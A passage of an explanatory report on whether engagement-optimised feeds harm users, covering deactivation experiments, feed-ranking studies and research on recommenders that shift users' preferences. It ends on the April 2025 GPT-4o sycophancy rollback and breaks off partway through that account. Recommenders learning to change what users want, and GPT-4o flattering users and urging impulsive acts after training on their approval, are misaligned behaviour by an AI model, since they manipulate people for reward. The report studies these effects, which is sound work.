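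This result depends on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The pool may have contained too few polite tweets from the other side for people to choose. The result also depends on how ties were broken, because people said yes to more than 60 per cent of the tweets, so there were usually more approved tweets than places in the feed. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people did not see more from their own side. The researchers also cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down the feed did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts.

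In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rank their own Twitter feeds by Schwartz's 19 values. A language model scored the values in each post, and the system ranked posts by these scores, weighted by how much each value mattered to the user. In the first experiment, with 141 people, the weights came from a questionnaire. In the second, with 250, people set the weights themselves and watched the feed change. They then saw the new feed and the original without labels and tried to identify which one reflected their values.

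People could tell the feeds apart, but the difficulty increased as they adjusted more values at once, then levelled off. Across 188 reranked feeds, the average Kendall correlation with the original order was 0.06. If there are no ties, this means the original and reranked feeds put about 53 per cent of pairs of posts in the same order, compared with the 50 per cent expected from shuffling. The method can therefore produce a very different feed that people recognise as reflecting their values. However, people may recognise a feed without preferring it, and a month of use could change their minds about the weights they chose.

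Ranking by values could also narrow what people see. Ziv Epstein, who worked on both studies of values, told 404 Media that he worried about "value echo chambers", where people see only content that matches the values they already hold. He speculated that many people also care about seeing a diverse range of content, but said he had no data on this. The young adults in the news study did consider the balance of perspectives when they described an ideal feed, but they were thinking about the feed as a whole. Neither Milli and colleagues' simulation nor a ranking that adds up each post's values lets people ask for that balance.

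## Does optimising for engagement make people worse off?

A feed can show people posts they would rather not see and still leave them better off than having no feed. To find out whether a product makes people worse off, researchers have to measure how they feel with and without it. In the largest experiments of this kind, researchers paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for several weeks.

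### Four weeks without Facebook

For *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2019), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 US midterm elections, through an ad that didn't reveal what the study was about. They asked each user how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their account for four weeks. They randomly divided the 61 per cent who named less than $102 into two groups, and paid one group $102 to deactivate. More than 90 per cent of that group complied.

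Deactivating freed an average of 60 minutes a day. People spent more time offline, both watching television alone and seeing friends and family, and less time on other websites and apps. Their knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, but their wellbeing improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Their answers to daily text messages asking how they felt also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount.

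Minutes of use seem to be a poor measure of happiness. In an experiment where people deactivated Facebook and so lost an hour of use a day, about 80 per cent of them agreed that deactivating had been good for them. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using the Facebook app 11 minutes a day less than the control group, a reduction of 22 per cent.

However, the payments people wanted for staying off Facebook suggest that they value it. When the researchers weighted the sample to resemble US Facebook users, the median payment for four weeks was $100 and the mean was $180. Economists often use such figures to estimate how much consumers gain from a free product. Multiplying $180 by 172 million US users gives $31 billion for four weeks. After four weeks off Facebook, people lowered their price for another four weeks by up to 14 per cent relative to the control group, which still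 left a large sum.

The survey answers and the payments therefore support opposite conclusions about whether Facebook makes people better off, and Allcott and colleagues leave open which should count. The wellbeing results also exclude anyone who asked for $102 or more, though the average payment includes them, so the experiment doesn't show how the people who valued Facebook most would have felt without it.

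### Why people keep using something that lowers their mood

People may want things from Facebook other than happiness, such as news or invitations. They may also use it more than they intend to. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this with about 2,000 US smartphone users. They tracked the time people spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, and randomly offered some of them one or both of the following:

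- a payment of $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over about three weeks;
- an app that let them set daily time limits for themselves, with no payment for doing so.

The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day while it lasted. In the three weeks after it ended, people still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. The limits people set for themselves cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Someone who was already spending as much time as they wanted would have no reason to set a limit that reduced their use.

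Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use. This is evidence for the impulsive behaviour in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which people keep scrolling after they would, on reflection, have stopped. The 31 per cent estimate depends on the economic model's assumptions, while the 22-minute figure comes directly from the experiment. Neither figure separates the effect of ranking from the effects of other features, such as notifications, or from the appeal of friends' posts.

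In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) found that people would pay to have a product taken away from everyone, which a lack of self-control can't explain. They asked US college students to put a price on deactivating their own account for four weeks while other students stayed on the platform, and then on deactivating the accounts of students across their university, including their own.

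| Average answer | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted for leaving alone | $59 | $47 |
| Amount the student would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |

Compared with the present situation, in which everyone is on TikTok, a student with the average answers would be $59 worse off if they left TikTok by themselves, because they would lose the app and miss out on what their friends are doing there. If everyone left, there would be less to miss out on, and the student would be $28 better off. The student therefore keeps using TikTok but would prefer that nobody at the university had it. If every student reasons this way, they all stay, although they would all prefer to leave together.

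People stay on the platform partly because leaving while others remain would put them at a disadvantage, so heavy use isn't a reliable sign of value. An ordinary A/B test can't detect this disadvantage, because it changes the product for some users while their friends remain on the platform. Deactivation experiments miss it too, because the people who leave still live among people who have stayed.

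The students' answers are weaker evidence than observing a month in which everyone actually left. Few people have experienced such a month, and some students may have been expressing disapproval of social media rather than predicting how they would feel. A collective trap also doesn't require engagement-based ranking, since a chronological feed could make non-users feel left out if all their friends were on it.

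### A larger test before the 2020 election

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger deactivation experiments, run in the six weeks before the 2020 US presidential election. Eight of the 27 authors worked at Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

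The participants were adults who used the platform for more than 15 minutes a day. The researchers paid 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off it for the first week only. The experiment therefore measures the effect of five additional weeks away. Because both groups had agreed to deactivate and had done so, they were less likely to answer differently just because one of them was in a deactivation study.

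At the end, participants reported how much of the time in the previous four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The estimates adjust for people who logged back in and compare not using the platform at all with using it as much as the control group did.

| Effect of deactivating | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the final survey | 17,802 | 13,480 |
| Improvement in the combined index (SD) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
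| Improvement in happiness (SD) | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Improvement in depression (SD) | 0.039 | 0.026 |
| Improvement in anxiety (SD) | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Minutes a day on the platform's own app | −37 | −20 |

These effects are small. Leaving Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile of the index. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the improvement is equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, so leaving Facebook had about 22 per cent of that effect and leaving Instagram about 15 per cent. (The paper gives the two percentages in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.) Seven earlier experiments, all much smaller, had found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations.

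The Facebook result is also better supported than the Instagram one. The project tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After Allcott and colleagues corrected for this, the Facebook effect remained significant but the Instagram effect did not.

Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.111 standard deviations. The estimates for young men and for older users of either sex were less than half as large, and the researchers could not distinguish them from zero. This fits public concern about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference between the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.062). Leaving Facebook, by contrast, produced larger gains among people over 35 than among younger users. Neither experiment included anyone under 18, the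 group that most of the public debate is about.

Heavier users did not gain significantly more from leaving than lighter users did on either platform, so the result does not support the idea that harm rises in proportion to time spent. The experiment may have been too small to detect the difference, or heavy users may get more out of the product.

### Is the effect too small to matter, or even real?

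Christopher Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, thinks the experiments found no reliable evidence that leaving social media helps. In the Reason article *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, he says a psychological effect must reach 0.21 standard deviations to be distinguished from noise, and 0.41 before people might notice it. He also points out that the three survey questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

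The effect size needed to distinguish a real effect from chance depends on the sample size. With 17,802 people, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of 0.060. But a large sample does not remove bias, and a slight tendency to give the answer the researchers seem to want could produce a difference this small. Ferguson's lower threshold makes more sense as an allowance for such biases than as a test for chance. Even if the effect is real, few individuals would notice an improvement of 0.06, but a small average change across a hundred million people can still matter, especially if some of them change much more than others.

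The sample was also unusual. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and those who did had been willing to leave for $25 a week. The election may have affected the results too. The control groups' mood was 0.07 to 0.09 standard deviations worse around the election than before or after it, and deactivation offset more than half of that drop. But people who were more involved in politics did not gain significantly more from leaving, although one might expect them to if political posts had caused the harm.

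Allcott and Gentzkow, who led the study, write in *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?* (2025) that it "clearly demonstrates" that a break from social media can improve people's emotional state. They add that their co-authors disagree about how far the results extend to other settings.

### Meta's own experiment

Meta ran its own deactivation study, called Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. The study became public in November 2025 through a court filing by US school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that, according to internal documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

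The filing alleges that Meta then stopped the research and did not publish it, saying that negative media coverage of the company had influenced the participants. One employee allegedly insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would look like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the study was a pilot to test whether a staged design could overcome the effect of participants' expectations. He said Meta did not continue because the design could not do this. According to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025), he said the pilot showed only that quitting Facebook improved the mood of participants who already thought it was harming them.

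Stone's objection is reasonable, because nobody can deactivate an account without knowing it. It also applies to the independent experiments. Having the control group deactivate for a week reduces the problem, but people who stay away for six weeks may still expect more benefit than those who do so for one. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge that they can't definitively rule this out.

Some evidence suggests that expectations are not the whole explanation. The 2018 study tested whether participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and found no sign of it. It also cites an experiment in which participants predicted that 20 minutes on Facebook would make them feel better, and then felt worse. Stone's account is harder to assess because Meta has not published the pilot. The public knows the direction of the pilot's results from documents selected by Meta's opponents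 for a court filing, *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), but does not know the size of the sample or of the effects. The filing argues that the case should go to trial, so it presents one side's evidence rather than a court's findings.

Even if the allegations are true, they add little to what is known about wellbeing, because a one-week study with the reported results would be consistent with the published experiments. The allegations matter more as evidence of what Meta knew and when.

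### What the courts decided

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing platforms that harm young people. The damages were $4.2 million for Meta and $1.8 million for Google (Reuters, *Meta, Google lose US case over social media harm to kids*, 2026). The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). On 26 August, a week after a federal trial began in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle claims by 47 states. It also agreed to cap children's daily time on Facebook and Instagram, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts (Ortutay, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). A second Los Angeles test case ended during jury selection in the autumn,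 when Meta and then Snap settled (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* and *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

None of this establishes how far engagement had diverged from users' wellbeing. The Los Angeles jury decided that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming one woman, who was 20 at the time of the trial. That finding is compatible with the average user being harmed a lot, a little or not at all. Her lawyers also focused on design features such as autoplay. According to an order by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the states accused Meta of deception, unfair practices and breaches of children's privacy law, but a company can deceive people about a risk of any size. A settlement avoids a verdict, and the amount depends partly on what each side expects to lose at trial.

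### The whole product and its ranking

The main limit of the deactivation experiments is that they remove everything at once. Someone who leaves Facebook loses the ranking, but also the friends' photographs, the groups, the adverts and the notifications. The following invented wellbeing scores show why this matters:

| | No app | App with a chronological feed | App with engagement-based ranking |
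|---|---|---|---|
| If ranking does harm | 100 | 103 | 98 |
| If ranking does good | 100 | 95 | 98 |

In both rows, people who leave the ranked app gain two points. In the first row, the ranking has turned a beneficial product into a harmful one, so optimisation has made people worse off. In the second, the product was harmful from the start and the ranking has made it less harmful. A deactivation experiment can't distinguish these cases because it measures only the first and last columns.

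Facebook's early history shows that a social network can harm people's mental health without a ranking algorithm, so the second row is possible. When the site spread from college to college in 2004 and 2005, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations at the colleges it reached, according to a study by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin that Allcott and colleagues discuss. Facebook had no news feed at the time, so engagement-based ranking can't have been the cause. The site has changed so much since then that the harm in 2020 may have had different causes.

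The measured effect of leaving an app also depends on what people do instead. In the 2020 experiments, people who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps. Those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way, and their total app use fell by only 9 minutes a day. The other apps included TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat, which also recommend content by predicting what users will engage with. The Instagram experiment therefore compares Instagram more with other apps than with life offline. If engagement-based ranking does similar harm on all these apps, most of that harm would not show up in the experiment's results.

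A better test would leave people on the platform and change only the ranking. Wang and colleagues' Twitter experiment did this and found no significant difference in satisfaction, but it was small, and satisfaction with a website is not the same as wellbeing. Facebook's internal comparison is more informative. It surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in wellbeing after six months of MSI ranking. If the two groups were equally large, the survey would probably have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations, a third of the effect of leaving Facebook, so the change to MSI probably did little direct harm to the average user's wellbeing. The comparison doesn't show that engagement-based ranking in general is harmless, because the older feed already took likes, comments and shares into account.

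The effect of ranking alone may well be smaller than the effect of the whole product, and detecting a small effect takes a very large trial. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, a simple trial with two equal groups needs about 8,700 people. If ranking accounted for a quarter of that effect, the trial would need about 140,000. Adjusting for how people felt beforehand would reduce these numbers, but outside researchers who rely on browser extensions would still struggle to recruit enough people. The platforms could easily recruit enough, since they already run ranking experiments on millions of users.

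## What if the system changes what people want?

Even a trial with 140,000 people would only compare the answers two groups give at the end. If a ranking changes what people care about, the groups may answer by different standards, and a higher score no longer has a clear meaning. A viewer who has come to enjoy angry politics may honestly rate an angry feed highly, even though it would have appalled them a year earlier.

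The earlier cases had a true objective to compare with the proxy, even if nobody could measure that objective well. When a system changes the preferences people use to judge it, several objectives could count as the true one, and someone has to choose between them.

### A reward that depends on the person

Computer scientists usually describe a system that makes a series of choices as a Markov decision process. It has states, actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function stays the same however much the user changes.

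Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. In their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person has a "cognitive state", θ, which covers everything that affects their evaluations, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. This changes two parts of the definition:

- The transition rule, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the chance that action a turns situation s into s′ and also turns the person from θ into θ′.
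- The reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), can give the same step a different score for each θ.

The definition leaves open which θ the designer should use. Carroll and colleagues call a process "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. If r(t, θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to step t, there are three obvious ways to add up the scores:

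initial preferences: Σ r(t, θ at the start)

final preferences: Σ r(t, θ at the end)

moment-by-moment preferences: Σ r(t, θ at step t)

### Ten days of cooking or ten days of rants

In this invented example, an app shows a viewer one video a day for ten days. The viewer likes cooking videos and dislikes political rants, but two days of rants are enough to change these preferences permanently.

| Viewer's tastes | Score for a cooking video | Score for a rant |
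|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | −4 |
| After two days of rants | 2 | 9 |

One policy shows only cooking videos and the other shows only rants.

| Preferences used to judge | Cooking policy | Rant policy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 60 | −40 |
| Final | 60 | 90 |
| Moment by moment | 60 | 64 |

The cooking policy doesn't change the viewer's tastes, so it scores 60 by all three measures. The rant policy scores 10 × −4 = −40 by the viewer's initial tastes and 10 × 9 = 90 by their final tastes. Judged by the viewer's tastes at each moment, it loses 8 points in the first two days and gains 72 in the other eight, for a total of 64. The cooking policy is therefore better by initial tastes but worse by the other two measures.

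A survey on day ten would show that the viewer is satisfied under either policy, and more satisfied under the rant policy. Unlike the user in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of temptation, this viewer has no regrets to report. Comparing the scores also assumes that a 9 from the changed viewer reflects more satisfaction than a 6 from the original viewer, which is as hard to establish as whether one person enjoys music more than another does.

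Judging both policies by the initial tastes may be a mistake. Suppose the second policy shows language lessons instead of rants, and the lessons are a chore for two days and a pleasure afterwards. Most people would then prefer the second policy, although every number in the tables is the same. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, in which an AI system turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The mathematics can show that the standards disagree, but not always which one is right.

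Developers often choose which preferences to optimise for without noticing. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over many visits roughly follows moment-by-moment preferences, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's comparisons of finished answers is closer to using final preferences, because people judge an answer after it may have persuaded or flattered them. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then optimises for them is using initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues caution that these matches are approximate.

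### Why planning ahead rewards a shift

A system that considers only the next video will choose cooking, because 6 is more than −4. It never reaches the third day of rants, when their value rises to 9. A system that plans for H days compares 6H for cooking with −8 + 9(H − 2) for rants. Cooking wins 48 to 46 over eight days, and rants win 55 to 54 over nine.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for settings with two sets of preferences and an irreversible switch between them. If the best long-run average score is higher after the switch than without it, maximising moment-by-moment scores will always favour the switch, provided the system plans far enough ahead. In the example, the averages are 9 with the switch and 6 without it. The system doesn't need any concept of manipulation, because training only has to find the sequence of videos with the highest total score.

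However, shortening the horizon can make things worse. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so a one-step system will choose it, while a system that plans ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A one-step system also can't plan influence that people would welcome, such as teaching a difficult idea over several lessons.

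### How a short-sighted learner can come to favour the long term

A developer can also reward long-term influence by accident. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied algorithms that change the data they will later receive. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by getting better at predicting clicks, but also if its readers become more predictable or the unpredictable ones leave. The paper calls the incentive to change readers hidden because, although it is present, a learner with access to only the current step would not normally learn the benefits of doing so.

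Krueger and colleagues tested whether learners trained only on immediate reward would act to improve their later rewards when a second process selected among them. They used population-based training, which trains several copies of a learner side by side and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. In a simple game, defecting earned half a point more than cooperating on the current step but reduced the next step's reward by a full point. Learners trained only on immediate reward should defect, and without population-based training they almost always did. With population-based training and large populations, they often cooperated. Copies that cooperated tended to have cooperated on the previous step too, so they had higher scores when selection took place.

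The second process isn't always necessary. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs even though the researchers had set it to ignore the future.

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where showing readers a topic increased their interest in it, and where readers came back more often if they liked the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. It caused more change than ordinary training only when the recommender was more than 60 per cent accurate, and less change below that level. The simulation shows that the training method can increase the change in readers' interests even when the performance measure stays the same. It can't show how much real readers change, because the researchers built the influence on readers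 into it.

This matters for companies that choose between ranking models with A/B tests. Even if each model predicts only the next click, a company that keeps the model with the best results after two weeks will favour models whose effects on users improve those results within that time. This is an extrapolation, because Krueger and colleagues did not study launch decisions. As a remedy, they proposed rotating learners between environments so that none could benefit from changes it had made itself. This worked well in the game but not on the simulated news site.

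### Estimating the shift before launch

Two years before the paper on changing rewards, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed testing a recommender for such effects before releasing it:

1. Train a model on records of what users saw and chose, so that it can infer their preferences and predict how these will change.
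2. Use the model to simulate how the same users would respond to the new recommender.
3. Score the items they choose by two sets of "safe" preferences: the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.
4. Add these scores to the recommender's training objective, so that it loses reward for shifting people away from the safe preferences.

They tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table gives average total scores for three recommenders.

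| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-term recommender scored higher than the one-step recommender when judged by users' current preferences, but lower on the other two measures. The same reversal occurred in the cooking example, but here a learning system produced it. The one-step recommender pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly.

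The penalty largely prevented the shift, but it cut the score based on current preferences by about 30 per cent. That is a large loss for a company whose engineers look for gains of 0.2 per cent. It is also unsurprising that the penalised recommender scored well on the safe preferences, because it was trained to do so.

In practice, a company would not know its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the model's estimates. In the simulation, these estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but understated the problem. The model estimated that the long-term recommender would score 1.28 when judged by users' initial preferences, but the true score was −0.08. The researchers had also designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences were more predictable, and therefore more engaged. A recommender may gain less from changing the preferences of real users.

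### Do real feeds change people's views?

Researchers can't observe a person's θ, but they can measure political attitudes before and after a change in the feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. The researchers moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months.

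The users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more posts from moderate friends. Yet their political knowledge, their views on issues and their feelings about the two parties did not change significantly.

This result shows only what happens when someone turns the algorithm off, so it doesn't establish that the algorithm has no effect on attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) tested the effects of turning it on as well as off, without the company's help. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned active US users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had been using the chronological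 feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations. An asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11* | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08* | 0.00 |
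| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12* | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on made people's views more conservative, and their views did not move back when it was switched off. Of those who switched to the algorithmic feed, 25.2 per cent called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The switching-off part of the experiment had three times as many people and would almost certainly have detected a change of 0.12 standard deviations, so a lack of data can't explain why it found no effect.

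Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic feed contained 20 per cent more conservative posts, 3 per cent more liberal posts and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off still followed the same accounts, so they continued to see much of the same material.

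Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. They were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but there may be others the researchers didn't measure, such as a stronger wish for control. The effects also seemed to come mainly from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

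If the explanation is right, the chronological timeline that Milli and colleagues used as a baseline is harder to interpret. The algorithm may have led people to some of the accounts they follow, in which case the baseline already reflected part of its influence.

### Moving only the hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed only the position of certain political posts in people's X feeds, whereas a chronological feed changes many things at once. They used a browser extension to move the posts up or down during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored each post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The extension moved posts with at least four of them.

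The experiment lasted ten days, and the reranking began after the third. The main outcome was affective polarisation, meaning how coldly people feel towards the other party, which participants rated from 0 to 100 degrees. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), gives these results relative to people whose feeds stayed the same:

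| Change to the feed | Participants | Exposure to hostile posts | Warmth towards the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91.2% | +2.11 degrees |
| Hostile posts added higher up | 529 | +23.1% | −2.48 degrees |

A two-degree change is roughly how much Americans' feelings about the other party have cooled every three years. But both estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees and −4.79 to −0.17 degrees. It is also odd that a 23 per cent increase in exposure had about as large an effect as a 91 per cent cut, although the two changes weren't exact opposites, because the added posts came from other participants' feeds and matched the reader's politics.

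Participants were probably not just giving the answers the researchers wanted, since 74 per cent said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X. Moving the hostile posts down also made people about 5 points less angry on a 100-point scale while they were using the feed, but a survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions. Beckwith notes in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that nobody knows whether the change in feelings about the other party lasts.

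The effect on engagement is also unclear. The preprint reported no significant change, but people with less hostile feeds in the published study spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments changed different things. Meta's chronological feed reduced uncivil content on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content, and these changes could have offset each other. Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) describes chronological ranking as a blunt instrument for this reason. Piccardi and colleagues instead isolated the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party.

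The outcomes differed too. Gauthier and colleagues found that views on policy and current events shifted but hostility between the parties did not, and the Meta study also found no change in hostility. People's feelings about the parties may be too settled for a general change of feed to move them, while opinions about a new war or criminal case are easier to influence. Piccardi and colleagues did shift those feelings with a stronger, more targeted change, and measured them the day after it ended. Guess and colleagues looked for effects over three months, by which time a temporary effect could have faded.

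Most Facebook users in 2020 had spent years with an algorithmic feed, so turning it off may not have undone its influence. This would explain why the Meta and X results differ, but nobody has run the opposite test on Facebook by introducing the algorithm to people who had never used it. Alternatively, Facebook's algorithm may have had little effect on political attitudes. X in 2023 also had a different owner and mix of content.

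Engagement-based ranking may also change what people believe about others. In an experiment on the social network Bluesky, it amplified toxic posts and made users think politics was more polarised, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026).

None of these experiments shows that a platform's training rewarded changing people's views. X's algorithm could have changed opinions just by showing people popular posts, even if the new opinions didn't make them easier to engage. To test for the incentive that Krueger and colleagues describe, researchers would need to know whether people became easier to engage after their views changed, and whether the company's training or launch decisions favoured models that changed people's views.

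### Which preferences should count?

Judging a system by people's *initial preferences* is appealing because it gives the system no credit for making people easier to please. The strongest objection is that it can lock people into views they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start, when he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to win him back if he changes his mind.

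Designing a system to serve people's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, however miserable he gets.

Another standard is *informed endorsement*, or what people would want if they knew all the relevant facts and could think about them calmly. It allows preferences to change but rules out those that depend on deception. But no one is ever fully informed and free of bias, so someone has to guess what people would want, and the guess may reflect the designer's values. And even if the viewer in the cooking example learned exactly how the rants had changed their tastes, they might still enjoy rants, while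 their original self, given the same facts, might still object. The standard gives a clear answer only if both would agree once informed.

A designer could limit the system's influence on people's preferences without deciding which preferences are right. One version requires that preferences develop as they would have without the system, but this would rule out much of what a good tutor or therapist does. Carroll and colleagues propose a more flexible rule, under which the system may influence a person only if, under every set of preferences they could come to have, they would rate its policy at least as highly as the system doing nothing.

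The main objection to this rule is that it often permits only doing nothing. In Bob's case, his two possible selves disagree so completely that no other policy passes. The rule also depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If doing nothing means having no app, which is worth zero to either version of the viewer, the app can show rants on up to six days in ten. With six rants and four cooking videos, the total is zero by the original tastes and 62 by the changed tastes. But if doing nothing means showing the cooking feed, even one rant breaks the rule, because it lowers the total by the original tastes from 60 to 50.

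On a real platform, the alternative to the recommender is even harder to specify. Carroll and colleagues' simulation used random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, but a random feed also influences what people want. A chronological feed seems more neutral, but on X it depends on which accounts people follow, and the algorithm had already affected those choices.

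## How did users' approval help make GPT-4o sycophantic?

The person who rates a chatbot's reply is often the person the reply flatters. OpenAI used such ratings to help train the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, when GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

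### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night changed its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation) |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
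| Friday 2 May | Published its second, more detailed account |

Users noticed the change immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI acknowledges that, more seriously, the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### What the tests showed before the release

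OpenAI's engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them into an update. The April update changed how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and recent data, among other things. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

The company then checked the combined model in four ways:

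- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as maths, coding and chat.
- Safety evaluations mostly tested what a malicious user could do with it.
- Experienced staff talked to it at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check".
- A/B tests gave it to a small number of users.

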